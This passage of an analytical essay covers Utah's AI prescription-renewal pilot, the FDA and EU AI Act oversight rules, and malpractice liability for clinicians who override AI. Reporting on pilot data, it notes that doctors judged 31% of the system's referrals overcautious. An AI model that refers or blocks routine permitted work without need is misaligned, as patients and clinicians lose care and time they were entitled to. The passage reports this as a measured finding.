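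The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the renewal pilot in a letter dated April 20, writing that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In its view, a refill is a clinical decision, since someone has to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and ask whether the medicine still works. Without this review, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board recommended suspending the program immediately.

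The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that the pilot was still in its first stage, in which a doctor approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The board was therefore objecting to renewals without that prior approval, which the contract provided for but which had not yet begun. Two months later, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board, asking it to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

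TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the first five months of data, which partly test the board's worry. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and judged 31% of the referrals overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, that is about 655 renewals that doctors endorsed, 65 that they would not yet have approved, 193 justified referrals and 87 unnecessary ones.

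In the 65 cases, the doctors wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system had not detected that the record held too little information for a decision, a weakness language models also showed in tests with incomplete records. The consequences seem to have been mild so far. An early status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, mentions no serious safety incidents after about three months and rates the reported disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". It also says that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

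According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, so some of the 65 disagreements may reflect ordinary differences between doctors. But agreement is a weak measure of accuracy. The reviewers judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, and if they saw its recommendation first, automation bias could have raised the agreement rate.

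The information a system cannot obtain may matter more than how it reasons. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic's software cannot take the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that a full health record is in principle a better basis than a list of past prescriptions when the decision depends on changes in test results or examinations. But it adds that doctors also often renew prescriptions without a complete record, because many record systems still do not exchange data well. That comparison is fair for patients whose doctors renew without checking, but less convincing for patients whose doctors would have ordered the test.

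Both pilots rely on a closed list of treatments, which excludes many of the unfamiliar cases that a novelty detector would otherwise have to catch. However, the list limits which drugs the software can prescribe much more than it limits which patients can request them, so a patient with a rare kidney disease can still request a common drug.

### What the FDA and the EU require

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the question whether the software is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in the renewal pilot.

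American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional, must not analyse medical images, and must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation rather than rely mainly on the software. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on these conditions is more relaxed than the 2022 version about software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate. The FDA treats urgent decisions more strictly, because a clinician may have no time to examine the reasons. Software that scans a patient's face and issues a prescription would seem to fall outside the exemption.

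The exemption encourages developers to show clinicians the reasons for a recommendation, which lets clinicians make an informed decision to override it. But clinicians may not use these reasons well. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not help clinicians recover from biased predictions.

For AI products that do count as devices, the FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 asks manufacturers to describe their training and test data, report performance for relevant subgroups and plan for monitoring after release. Under separate guidance, a manufacturer can get specified updates cleared in advance, along with the tests that each update must pass. This addresses a risk that Michelle Mello of Stanford raised about the Utah pilot. According to TechTarget, she warned that once an organisation has accepted a system, the supplier may change it substantially with much less scrutiny.

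Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article obliges the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

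These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for many high-risk uses, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved it to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

Article 14 protects a clinician's freedom to override more explicitly than the American rules do. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, and it sets no standard for how well people must perform. A hospital could comply fully and still have reviewers whose overrides make outcomes worse, as the bail judges' did. Recording overrides and their results, as Meehl proposed for clinicians who claimed exceptions, would show whether the overrides help.

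### Accountability and the price of disagreeing

Parsons and Rodman (October 2026) instead defend the human role in medicine on grounds of accountability. They argue that a person should remain responsible for the decision even if the machine is right more often. Evidence that people miss a model's errors does not refute this argument, because it does not depend on people catching those errors.

Holding doctors responsible for automated decisions has consequences for how hospitals organise the work. A doctor can fairly answer for a decision only with the power to refuse it, enough time to consider it and access to the facts. On this view, genuine responsibility depends partly on the freedom to override. A doctor who signs hundreds of automated renewals a day is responsible for them but has little freedom to override them.

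Accountability may not require a person to make each decision, since a hospital or a supplier can also pay compensation, explain what went wrong and lose its permission to operate. If clinicians' overrides add errors, leaving the final decision to them harms patients. The argument for having a person decide is strongest when the decision depends on what a patient values, because error rates cannot show which choice was right.

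Under Utah's renewal contract, the clinician named as the prescriber may not be the one held responsible. The state promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that relied on the AI, as long as the clinician has no direct contact with the patient. Injured patients can still seek any legal remedy from Doctronic, but Mello found the contract unclear about the company's accountability for prescribing errors. The state's slides list later changes to the terms to clarify liability. Utah is also considering whether to license AI systems somewhat as it licenses physicians, with a supervised "digital residency". The American Medical Association's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* sets out the opposite policy, that AI cannot hold a physician's licence.

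Where a doctor remains responsible, the courts may discourage disagreement with the AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on two simulated malpractice cases run by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of the mock jurors sided with the patient. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% took the patient's side. Both figures were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

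Jurors may have had a reason for this, since a flag is evidence and ignoring it without a second look can be careless. But they see only the overrides that ended badly. In the earlier example, where true cases are rare, only one in twelve of the detector's flags is right. A radiologist who dismisses all twelve spares eleven people further tests, and none of them will ever sue, but the patient whose case was missed may. The legally safest course is to order follow-up tests for all twelve, which Bernstein calls defensive medicine. Clinicians face little legal risk when they overrule an AI that reports nothing wrong, so the legal pressure is mainly against dismissing its warnings.

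The study also suggests a partial remedy, since fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they heard the AI's error rate. A hospital that has tested a model locally and tracked its false alarms can supply that figure, so the records that protect patients could also protect a doctor who had good reason to disagree with the model. Bernstein's group has also found that double-checking AI results may reduce the legal risk, although Bettelheim asks whether doctors have time to do this.

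Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for federal and state legislation to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients. Such legislation would help doctors who followed bad AI advice, but it would do little for the radiologists in the mock trials, because the AI was right and the harm came from overriding it. A law that protected doctors only when they followed the AI would give them another reason not to contradict it.
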